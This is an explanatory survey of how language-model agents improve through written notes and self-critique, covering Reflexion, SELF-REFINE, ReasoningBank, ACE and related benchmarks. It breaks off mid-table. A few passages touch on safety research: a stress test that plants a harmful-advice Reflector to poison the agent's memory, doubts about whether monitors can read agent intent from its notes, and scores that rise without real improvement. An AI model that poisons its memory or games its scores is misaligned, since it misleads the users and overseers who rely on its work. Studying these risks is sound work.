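# Verbal self-improvement in language-model agents, and what happens when agents adapt to one another

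## What verbal self-improvement is and why other learners change it

Verbal self-improvement is a way for a language-model agent to get better at a task without retraining. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps, through tools or inside some environment, and receives the result of each step. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a note in ordinary words about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns input into output, do not change.

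*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) prints one such case in full. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, had to "examine the mug with the desklamp" in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores by typing commands and reading short replies. The agent searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, where it saw a mug and a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, then wrote that it needed to find a lamp and listed likely places, although the lamp was still in front of it. It went on to desk 2, which had no lamp, wrote that it had found one, and twice gave the command to use it. The reply each time was "Nothing happens", and the attempt failed.

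The agent then wrote in a note to itself that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It planned to start the next attempt at desk 1, where the lamp was, and then look for the mug. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

The note's diagnosis was probably wrong. On the second attempt the agent again took the mug before it touched the lamp, the order that the note had blamed for the failure. The useful part of the note seems to have been the location. A note can therefore help without explaining the failure correctly, which is a reason to be cautious about Shinn and colleagues' suggestion, elsewhere in the paper, that people could monitor such notes to check what an agent intends. A single case also can't establish that the note caused the success, since a second attempt without it might have succeeded too.

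### The loop

The desk-lamp case has the five steps that all such systems share in some form: an attempt, an evaluation, a written lesson, storage, and a new attempt. The evaluator, which judges the attempt, can be a test suite, the environment, a person or a model. The written lesson is called a reflection, a note that an agent writes about its own attempt and uses to guide later ones. Memory is text stored from earlier attempts that goes back into the agent's input.

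In symbols, attempt number $t$ runs as follows:

$$\tau_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g, m_t), \qquad f_t = E(g, \tau_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = U(m_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

Here $g$ is the task and $m_t$ is the memory that the agent reads before attempt $t$. The model has weights $\theta$, and its behaviour $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability to each course of action, given a task and a memory. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from"; it is used because the same model with the same input can act differently on different runs. The trajectory $\tau_t$ is the record of everything the agent did and saw. The evaluator $E$ turns the task and the trajectory into feedback $f_t$, which may be a bare "fail" or a page of comments. The update rule $U$ takes the old memory, the trajectory and the feedback and produces the memory for the next attempt. The weights have no subscript $t$ because they do not change between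 attempts.

For the desk lamp, $m_1$ was empty, $\tau_1$ was the search through the room, $f_1$ was "fail", and $m_2$ held the note about desk 1.

The rule $U$ writes the note and decides what to keep. In Reflexion, the agent simply keeps its last few notes, usually one to three, because a model's input has limited room. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three steps: one mechanism proposes candidate changes, a selection rule picks one or none, and only then does the system commit the change. The steps are separate because a change that helped once should not necessarily shape later, different tasks, and a loop that stores whatever worked doesn't check whether it should.

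Memory is only one part of an agent that can change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same update to the whole system, so that the next agent is a function of the current agent, its trajectory and its feedback. "Agent" here includes the model, the prompt and memory, the tools, and the architecture that connects them. An agent is self-evolving if its own experience changes any of these parts during use. The survey defines the goal as the highest total score over a sequence of tasks, so what counts as improvement depends on what the score measures.

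### Where the change stays

Improvements made only to the current answer are the shortest-lived. In self-refinement, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) developed this into a general method. The model can draw on earlier drafts and criticisms because they stay in its input during the task, but it starts the next task without them. Gao and colleagues call an agent self-evolving in the strict sense only if the effect on its behaviour lasts, although their survey also includes looser, early forms of the idea as "proto-evolution".

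Stored memory outlasts the task. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agent memory in much the same way, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's work on memory. It means knowledge that Claude gains from experience and retains between sessions. This excludes changes to the weights, what the model picks up within a single conversation, and compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of a long conversation to make room for more. Chen and colleagues separate memory from mere storage by testing whether an agent writes to its library and later acts on what it wrote. A system that only looks things up in a fixed library does not learn from experience, because nothing it does alters the library.

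Some agents save working scripts as tools or rewrite the sequence of steps they follow. Like notes, these changes are stored outside the weights, where a person can open and delete them.

Training adjusts the model's weights using its own attempts, so the new behaviour doesn't depend on a stored note. The change is also much harder to inspect. A note influences the agent only when it is put back into the input, whereas the altered weights are used in everything the model does, including tasks unrelated to the lesson.

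### Where the feedback comes from

In ALFWorld, the agent got feedback from the environment, through replies during the task and a final verdict. A compiler also provides environmental feedback when it rejects a program. A person can give feedback by correcting a draft or stating a preference. Finally, the feedback can come from the model itself, as in SELF-REFINE, where the same model writes the answer and the criticism.

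External feedback is information about an attempt that the model could not have produced by rereading its own answer. The message "Nothing happens" is external because rereading could not have told the agent how the simulated lamp would respond. When a model revises without such information, researchers call it intrinsic self-correction. The distinction is less clear-cut in programming. In Reflexion's programming experiments, the model writes its own tests, which is internal work and may contain mistakes, but a computer then runs the code against those tests, and the result is information the model did not have.

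Commercial systems mix these sources. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes two functions, Outcomes and Dreaming, that Anthropic added to its agent platform in 2026. In Outcomes, a developer writes a list of criteria, such as "The CSV file contains a price column with numerical values", and a separate grader checks the agent's work against the list without seeing the agent's reasoning. The agent then revises its current answer, three times by default and twenty at most. Dreaming reviews as many as 100 past sessions for recurring errors and successful workflows, and builds a new stored memory from them.

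The grader's comments count as external when they give the agent information it didn't already have. An agent could find a missing price column by rereading its own file, so a second model that points out the omission only draws the agent's attention to it. A grader would add external information if it ran the file through another program or applied criteria the agent had never seen.

### Origins

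The cycle of attempt and correction comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward. The agent then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. With large models this usually takes many attempts and changes to the weights that require a lot of computation. Shinn and colleagues kept the cycle but made the adjustments in text. They treat the memory and the model together as the policy, so adding a note changes the policy while the model stays fixed. Written feedback can also be more informative than a numerical reward. From a reward of zero the agent learns only that it failed, but a sentence can name the step that went wrong and propose another. Finding that step is an old difficulty in reinforcement learning, called the credit assignment problem, and the desk-lamp note shows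 that putting the feedback into words does not remove it.

The other precursor is few-shot prompting, in which a person puts a few worked examples in the model's input and the model follows their pattern. This showed that text alone could change a model's behaviour. A reflection also works as text in the input, but the agent writes it from its own experience. Reflexion and SELF-REFINE, both from 2023, combined the two ideas and introduced most of the terms that later work uses.

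### When the surroundings learn too

ALFWorld resets the room between attempts, so the lamp is on desk 1 again at the second attempt and the agent's note is still true. In environments that can change between attempts, a note is a guess about the future. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes this difficulty for Claude, which has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

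An agent's surroundings can change for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar service that takes participants' names in a field called "attendees". An agent learns this by using the service. The service then renames the field "guests" without warning, and what the agent correctly learned now causes errors. People change as well. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) deals with a robot that remembers rules for helping someone through a daily routine, and with what happens to those rules when the person switches to another routine.

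In both examples the agent can catch up. The calendar service did not rename its field because of anything the agent had written in its notes, and it will not rename it again once the agent learns the new name. A partner who also learns may do exactly that. Give two agents, A and B, a memory each:

$$m^A_{t+1} = U_A(m^A_t, \tau_t, f^A_t), \qquad m^B_{t+1} = U_B(m^B_t, \tau_t, f^B_t)$$

The trajectory $\tau_t$ is now a joint record that depends on both memories. What A writes changes how A acts, which changes what B sees and therefore what B writes. B's new note then changes the situation that A's note was about. This is mutual adaptation, in which two or more parties each change in response to the other's changing behaviour.

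*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses a predator and its prey as its running example. Suppose each chooses between a left and a right path, and the predator catches the prey if both choose the same one. Both write a note after every round.

| Round | Predator waits | Prey runs | Result | Predator's note | Prey's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
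| 1 | right | left | escape | It ran left. Wait left. | Left is safe. |
| 2 | left | left | capture | Waiting left works. | Left is watched. Run right. |
| 3 | left | right | escape | It ran right. Wait right. | Right is safe. |
| 4 | right | right | capture | Waiting right works. | Right is watched. Run left. |

The cycle repeats from round 5. Each note is accurate about the round just played, but half of the notes are bad advice for the next one. If the prey had always run left, the predator's first note would have led to a capture in every later round. Instead, it led to only one, because the prey learned from that capture to run right.

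A cleverer predator might notice that the prey changes sides after each capture and wait on the other side. It would then catch the prey every time until the prey revised its rule.

This can happen even when agents share a goal. Suppose two agents want to meet but go to different doors. If each writes "my partner uses the other door, so go there", they swap doors and miss each other again, and they will keep doing so as long as both learn the same lesson in the same way. If only one had learned, they would have met on the second attempt.

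Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the moving-target problem, or non-stationarity. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues observe that most of what the field knows about single learners no longer holds when several agents learn at once in a shared environment. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change while the environment's rules and the agent's policy stay fixed, because other agents have updated their policies. The score of an agent that keeps notes can therefore fall even though its notes, weights and task have not changed. More attempts will not average this effect out as they would bad luck, because the variation comes from the other agents' learning, as *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, and learning, unlike random noise, has a direction.

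A person who works with an agent is also a learner of this kind. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes personal assistants as a feedback loop in which each interaction updates the agent's picture of the user, which then guides what the agent does next. The user also learns what the assistant does well and phrases requests accordingly, so the behaviour the agent records is partly a response to the agent itself.

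### Kinds of study

Much of the research on single agents compares attempts with and without notes or criticism, and the difference indicates what the text contributed on that task. In some of these experiments the model receives outside feedback, and in others it reviews its answer without any. Other experiments test whether training can make a model better at using reflections. Some researchers check whether a higher score still reflects improvement in what it is meant to measure, or run the same safety tests on an agent before and after it has gathered experience. The 2023 papers used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weaknesses may not persist in the models of late 2026.

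Experiments on single agents usually hold the surroundings fixed, which makes cause and effect easier to separate but leaves out mutual adaptation. Studies of people and agents let both sides change, but with less control. Theory and small games give exact results for very simple players. Experiments with pairs of agents that check each other's work, and with markets and larger groups, replace these players with language models. Observations of agents in use and incident reports come closest to real conditions, but they usually lack a comparison group, so they can establish that something happened more easily than why.

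## Experiments with feedback from outside the model

Reflexion, the system behind the desk-lamp example, remains the usual starting point for experiments in which an agent receives outside feedback on its attempt. Later designs changed what the agent writes in its notes and how long it keeps them. By 2026, researchers had also begun to compare using these notes with letting the agent try again without any, which takes less compute.

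### Reflexion's algorithm

Reflexion divides the work among three roles. The actor is a language model that attempts the task. In ALFWorld it follows ReAct, a method in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions. The evaluator scores the attempt, often just as pass or fail. The self-reflection model, a language model with different instructions, reads the score, the record of the attempt and any earlier notes, then writes a new note. The memory holds up to three notes in ALFWorld and one in the programming experiments. Once it is full, each new note replaces the oldest. The loop stops when an attempt passes.

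The evaluator differs from task to task. ALFWorld signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has become hopeless, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule for giving up. The agent stops and reflects if it repeats an action and gets the same reply more than three times, or takes more than 30 actions. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the reference answer. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and a computer ran them.

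The outside information was the simulated room's replies, whether an answer matched the reference answer, and the results of running code. The researchers, who knew what a stuck agent looks like, supplied the rule for giving up.

### Reflexion's results in 2023

With GPT-3 as the model, the ALFWorld agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts, counting a task as complete if any attempt succeeded. The comparison agent, which retried without notes, stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts and finished about 22 percentage points lower. Shinn and colleagues found that agents without notes often acted as if they were holding an object they had never picked up, and that notes removed almost all of these failures. Notes also helped in rooms with many drawers and shelves, because the agent could spread its search over several attempts.

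The programming experiments used GPT-4, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems.

| Problems | GPT-4, one program | GPT-4 with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Leetcode Hard, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |

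The Leetcode set has 40 problems, so the doubled score is a rise from three solved problems to six.

Shinn and colleagues attribute the loss on MBPP Python to the model's own tests. Of the programs that passed those tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent stops when its tests pass, so it submits these wrong programs without revising them. This explains why the loop gained little on MBPP, but not why it scored below a single attempt, since a wrong program that passes at the first attempt would have been wrong without the loop too. Unless the difference is chance, the loop must have replaced some correct programs with wrong ones. The same experiment suggests how that could happen. Of the MBPP programs that failed the model's tests, 59% were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. When a correct program fails a faulty test, the agent revises it, and a revision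 that passes the faulty test may well be wrong.

Shinn and colleagues tested which parts of the loop mattered by removing them one at a time on the 50 Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full loop solved 68%. With notes but no tests, the score fell to 52%, because the model could not detect when a program was already correct and kept editing it. With tests but no notes, the score stayed at 60%, because the compiler and tests exposed errors but the model did not use them to make better repairs. The notes and tests seem to help only when combined, though a difference of 8 points here is only four problems.

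In two experiments, Reflexion also did not improve results at all. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a request, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the scores were not improving and the agent's notes were not useful. They attribute this to the shop's search engine needing more varied queries than the agent would try. With starchat-beta, a much weaker model than GPT-4, the HumanEval score was 26% both with and without the loop, averaged over eight runs.

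The HotPotQA results need the most care. With GPT-4 and ReAct, the score on 100 questions rose from 39% to 51%. But after every attempt the loop checked the answers against the reference and retried only the wrong ones, so the score could not fall. The 51% is comparable with the score of retries that use the same check but no notes, not with the score of a single attempt, because someone who asks a question once has no such check. Shinn and colleagues also ran retries without notes, and reported that these did not correct any of the questions the agent had failed at first.

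Another experiment tested whether a written reflection helps the agent more than rereading its last attempt alone. Both versions of the agent reread the attempt before trying again, and the one that also got a reflection scored 8 points higher.

### ReasoningBank

A Reflexion agent uses its notes to retry the same task. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a memory that carries lessons from one task to others. The agent tries each task once, in sequence, and never sees a correct answer.

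After an attempt, the same model reads the request, the agent's actions and the final state of the web page, and judges whether the attempt succeeded. It then writes at most three notes, in which it is instructed to explain why a successful approach worked, or what went wrong in a failed one and how to prevent it. Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and a short piece of advice, which should apply beyond the particular website or request.

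The system adds new notes to the pool and never combines or deletes old ones. To retrieve notes, it converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for requests with similar meanings. It then finds the past task whose request is closest to the new one and puts that task's notes into the agent's instructions. Before each step, the agent must discuss whether to use them.

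In one example, a user asked for the date of their first purchase in a shop. The agent without memory read a table headed "Recent Orders" and gave the latest date. The agent with memory followed an earlier hint, opened the full order history and found the correct date.

Ouyang and colleagues ran most of their tests on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as shops, forums and a code-hosting service. Over 684 tasks, memory raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 54.0% to 57.4%. The agent attempted each task once, and notes from a task could affect only later tasks, so these scores are comparable with ordinary single-attempt scores. Transfer to unfamiliar kinds of website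 was much weaker in absolute terms. In the part of the Mind2Web benchmark that tests this, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 1.6% of whole tasks with memory and 1.0% without.

Judging attempts and writing notes added about 3,700 tokens per task (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The agent also reached its goal in fewer steps, which saved about 1,500 tokens, so the net increase was only 4.3%. Notes from one past task helped more than notes from four. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 49.7% with notes from one task, and 44.4% with notes from four.

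The judge was right only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found similar success rates at any accuracy from 70% to 90%, though perfect labels gave the best result. A note about a misjudged attempt may still correctly describe where things are on the site, much as the desk-lamp note did. The model judges its own attempts, so the outside information here comes from the pages the agent visits.

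On the same shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash without memory solved 47.6% in two attempts and 52.4% in five, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. With memory, it solved 49.7% in one attempt, so the notes helped more than one extra attempt but less than four. Counting any success assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt. When the model had to choose the best of its five attempts itself, it solved only 42.2%. Notes from other tasks are thus most useful when nobody can check the answer. Ouyang and colleagues measured success, steps and tokens, which would not reveal any change in how safely the agent behaves.

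### ACE and GEPA

ReasoningBank never edits a note. Letting a model rewrite its whole memory carries a different risk, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier memory system, in AppWorld, a simulation in which agents write code to operate email, file storage and other everyday applications. After 60 steps, the memory was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no memory.

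Agentic context engineering, or ACE, prevents this by not having the model rewrite its memory. The memory is a "playbook" of separate entries, each holding one strategy, fact or common mistake, an identifier, and counts of how often the entry was useful and how often it was harmful. A Generator attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or harmful. A Reflector studies the attempt and draws lessons from it, in up to five rounds. A Curator turns the lessons into a few new entries. Ordinary code, not a language model, then adds these to the playbook, updates the counts, and removes near-duplicates by comparing the entries' embeddings. On AppWorld's normal-difficulty tasks, ACE scored 76.2% with these small updates and 67.3% without them.

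ACE can learn offline from training tasks, then use the finished playbook on new tasks. It can also learn online by attempting each test task once and updating the playbook after each attempt. With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, offline learning raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector could see the correct solutions, and to 57.2% when it could see only the results of running the agent's code. Online learning without access to correct solutions raised GPT-5.1's score on the normal-difficulty tasks from 54.2% to 65.8%.

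The gains shrink or vanish where the outside signal is poor. FiNER is a benchmark in which the model must label terms in financial reports, and a wrong label produces no error message. By itself, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7%, and after offline learning with correct answers it scored 78.3%. After online learning without correct answers, it scored only 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues also tested a Reflector instructed to write harmful advice. The FiNER score fell to 66.7% when this Reflector was used at every step. When it was used at only every fifth step, most of the lessons in the playbook were still sound, and the score was 76.1%, well above that of the model alone.

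ACE's main cost is the extra input the agent reads when it uses the playbook. On AppWorld, the agent read about 113% more input tokens than the same agent without a playbook. Providers can store the processed playbook and reuse it, which cut the input bill by 82.6% in a test with GPT-5.1. Zhang and colleagues compared ACE with other ways of preparing a model's input, but not with an agent that used the same number of tokens on further attempts.

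One of those rivals was GEPA, which improves the instructions in a prompt. It runs the agent, has a model diagnose the errors in the record and rewrite the prompt, and tests the new version on separate tasks. It keeps a varied set of strong prompts to avoid getting stuck improving a single one. GEPA tends to produce short, general instructions, while ACE accumulates detail. On AppWorld, GEPA scored 46.4% against ACE's 59.4%, but it did slightly better than ACE on the moderate and challenging questions of a database benchmark.

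Preparing ACE also took 80.8% fewer input tokens than preparing GEPA, largely because ACE doesn't retest every candidate. The counts of rollouts, or trial runs, are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues give 357 for ACE and 1,434 for GEPA in the main text, but 2,075 and 1,455 in an appendix. A rollout in the appendix averages about 19,000 input tokens for ACE and 140,000 for GEPA, so the appendix probably uses a different unit for each method. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), whose method also revises the procedure for building the memory, reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts, but that comparison depends on how rollouts are counted.

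### Comparisons with plain retries

An agent that learns nothing can still look as if it improves. Let $p_i$ be the probability that it solves task $i$ in one attempt, and suppose that its attempts are independent and a referee stops it at the first success. The expected share of $n$ tasks solved within $k$ attempts is

$$S_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

This share grows with $k$ even though each $p_i$ stays the same. The contribution of the notes is therefore the score with notes after $k$ attempts minus $S_k$. Subtracting $S_1$, the score of a single attempt, would wrongly attribute the gains from retrying alone to the notes.

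*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeated Reflexion's HotPotQA experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agent answered 36% of the questions correctly on the first attempt. After five attempts, it had answered 49% correctly with notes and 50% without. Retrying without notes solved 14 questions that the agent had first missed, whereas Shinn and colleagues had reported none. If the agent had had a 36% chance of solving each question on every attempt, it would have solved 89% after five, so it was likely to keep missing most of the questions it had first missed.

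Bai and colleagues' main experiment used newer but small and inexpensive models. Every method started from the same first attempt at each task and had six attempts in all. MiniWoB consists of short tasks on web pages, and WebShop is the shopping task at which Reflexion failed in 2023. ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet normally learn across tasks, so Bai and colleagues adapted them to learn from repeated failures at one task.

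| Model and benchmark | Plain retries | Reflexion | ACE, adapted | Dynamic Cheatsheet, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniWoB | 87.3% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | 82.5% | 85.9% | 84.5% | 81.6% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, MiniWoB | 82.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WebShop | 45.0% | 51.0% | 59.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | 39.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
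| GLM-4.7-FlashX, WebShop | 50.0% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 39.0% |

Reflexion beat plain retries in four of the six settings. Its largest gain was 16 points (95% interval 8 to 25), with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, so the 2023 failure on WebShop was not a permanent limit of the method. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, Reflexion did worse than retrying on both benchmarks, although the 4-point drop on 100 WebShop tasks could be chance. The comparison also favours Reflexion because it equalises attempts but not tokens, and an agent that keeps notes uses extra tokens to write and reread them.

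Notes can do harm because a failed attempt usually has several possible explanations. If the agent picks the wrong one, its note commits every later attempt to that diagnosis, while an attempt without the note might find another approach. In ALFWorld, again with GPT-4o-mini, Bai and colleagues randomly hid the notes from the agent. After six attempts, agents that always saw their notes had solved 76.1% of the tasks, agents that never saw them 74.6%, and agents that saw them three times out of four 81.3%. The agents that always saw their notes solved 15 tasks that the agents without notes missed, but missed 13 that those agents solved.

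Bai and colleagues then had the model list several explanations for a failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. This method scored higher than plain retries in all six settings, though with GLM-4.7-FlashX the difference could be due to chance. They tested their own method on the same benchmarks where they had found the problem, and no independent results are available to confirm theirs.

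Li and Tao (2026), in *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, show how much of a gain can come from extra attempts alone. On 89 command-line tasks, Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 7.9% in one attempt, 23.6% in five and 25.8% in five with reflections. On 51 database questions, the corresponding figures were 39.2%, 49.0% and 58.8%, so reflections seemed to add more. But reflections gave no statistically significant benefit over five plain attempts on any of the four benchmarks. Gains were significant on two benchmarks when the agent used tree search, in which it can return to an earlier point and try another branch. The samples were small. The experiment also doesn't isolate what a model can learn from its own notes, because the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reflections even when Haiku 3.5 did the task.

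*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested agents on a visual puzzle about unscrewing bolts. After a failure, it restarted them with their history erased, with their history intact, or with a structured account of what they had tried, why it might have failed and what to do next. In a follow-up with three models, the same failure returned in 12, 16 and 15 of 18 retries respectively. The written account had no detectable effect on how many puzzles the agents completed, but the samples were small and repeated runs often ended differently.

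The right information can still help far more than another try alone. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) gave three open models a second attempt at long tasks they had failed. The retry raised overall success by 2 to 3 points without memory and by 20 to 31 points with a helpful memory. This result doesn't show whether an agent can produce such a memory from its own failure, and the other experiments are much less encouraging on that question.

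### Self-written lessons and skills on 2026 models

Much of the work in 2026 concerns skills, which are stored instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. *SkillsBench* (2026) had agents write skills for a task and then solve it with those skills alone. They scored lower than agents with no skills, by 8.1 points with Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Curated skills raised the same systems' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average in the benchmark's first edition, so the problem has persisted with newer models.

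These agents wrote their skills before attempting the task and had no feedback to learn from. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that any extra advice helps than against the value of lessons from experience. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests investment tasks, also found that self-written skills usually gave no immediate benefit, and points out that the agent had to write the skill, load it and solve the task within the same 12 turns. It did not test whether skills improve when an agent keeps and corrects them over many tasks.

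*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) found that skills drawn from past attempts helped on average across five domains, but the effect varied widely, and in some cases a skill made the agent worse. Neither the model's size nor how sensible a skill sounded reliably predicted whether it would help. This makes it risky for a person to approve a memory just by reading it.

A more dependable approach is to test a lesson before storing it. *SkillGen* (2026) built skills from training runs and tested them on a separate part of the training data before using them on new tasks. Average accuracy rose for all eight models, by 3.3 to 10.1 points. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) checked proposed corrections against a world model, which predicts how the environment would respond to an action. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this improved both ReAct and Reflexion on all 12 benchmarks, by 12.6 points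 on average. Storing the same kind of advice without the check produced a smaller gain. *COUNTERMEM* reduced the number of calls the agent needed per solved task by 3.6 on one benchmark but increased it by 0.5 on another.

Reflection may not be worthwhile when a task gives an agent little to discover. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tried ReAct and Reflexion with several models, including GPT-5-mini, on requests that involve many household devices. Both methods brought only marginal gains compared with models already tuned to the domain. They looked more promising for recovering from faults such as a power failure or a device that goes offline, where the agent has to find out what is wrong.

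### What benchmark gains can show

When two groups of agents share the same model, tasks, first attempts and referee, and only one group reads notes, a clear difference between them is the effect of the notes in that setting. That effect may not carry over to another model. On the same shopping tasks, Reflexion improved results with GPT-5.4 nano but apparently worsened them with GLM-4.7-FlashX. To test whether notes are worth the extra tokens, an experiment would also have to let the group without notes use the same number of tokens on retries, which Bai and colleagues did not do.

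A higher score also doesn't show what the agent has become better at. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that access to a relevant skill raised every model's score, by 5.5 to 22 points, but mainly because the models followed the skill's instructions more closely. Those instructions were often preferences for one way of working over others. If the scoring rewards following them, the score rises even when the finished work is no more useful. Smaller models gained more than larger ones in the same family, so results from small models may overstate the gain for larger ones.

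How a benchmark treats unfinished work can also change the result. *FinSkillBench* warns that leaving out invalid answers and runs that hit the turn limit makes agents look more reliable than they would be in use. This could seriously distort results for agents that keep notes, because writing and reading the notes uses up turns and may be why a run doesn't finish.

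## Experiments in which a model criticises its own answers

In Reflexion's programming experiment, the agent did worse with notes alone than with a single attempt, because without tests it could not tell when a program was already correct. In intrinsic self-correction, a model never has an outside check like those tests, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether the method works. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they obtained the first answer and what determined when the model stopped revising.

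### SELF-REFINE

Madaan and colleagues used one model with separate prompts for drafting, giving feedback and revising. Each prompt includes worked examples. The sample feedback points to the faulty phrase or line and proposes a change. In one case, the model wrote a loop to add the numbers from 1 to $N$. It then criticised the loop as slow and suggested the formula $N(N+1)/2$, which it used in the next draft.

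For a model $M$, a task $x$, drafts $y_t$ and feedback $f_t$, the loop is:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{draft}}, x), \qquad f_t = M(p_{\text{feedback}}, x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{revise}}, x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t)$$

The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in these experiments, or when the feedback signals that the draft needs no more work.

The table gives scores before and after revision for three OpenAI models of 2022 and 2023.

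| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue response | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Acronym generation | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Code readability | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Constrained generation | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Code optimisation | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
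| Mathematics | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The rows use different measures. For mathematics, the score is the share of problems solved. For dialogue, judges chose the better of the first draft and the revision, so each model's two scores add up to 100. GPT-4's 74.6 means the judges preferred the revision about three times as often as the draft, but it doesn't measure how much better the revisions were. People did some of the judging and GPT-4 did some, and Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices correlated well with people's.

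The tasks also differ. Many different replies would suit a user who mentions an interest in table tennis, so a rewrite is unlikely to turn a good reply into a bad one. Faults are also easy to see on rereading. Here, the feedback was that the draft contained no information about table tennis. A mathematics problem, by contrast, has one correct answer, and a single wrong operation can be hard to notice in an argument that otherwise reads well.

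ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics answers was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although about 25% of the answers were wrong, so it missed at least about three-quarters of the wrong answers. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose from almost nothing to more than 5 points.

The content of the feedback mattered most in sentiment reversal, where the model rewrites a text to express the opposite feeling. ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general advice and 0 when it revised without feedback. In code optimisation, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Most of the improvement there came in the first round.

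### Correct-answer labels and weak first prompts

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether earlier gains on reasoning tasks would remain without outside help. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They had a model answer, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, they checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as it was right. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer.

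| Model and benchmark | One answer | Revised, with labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
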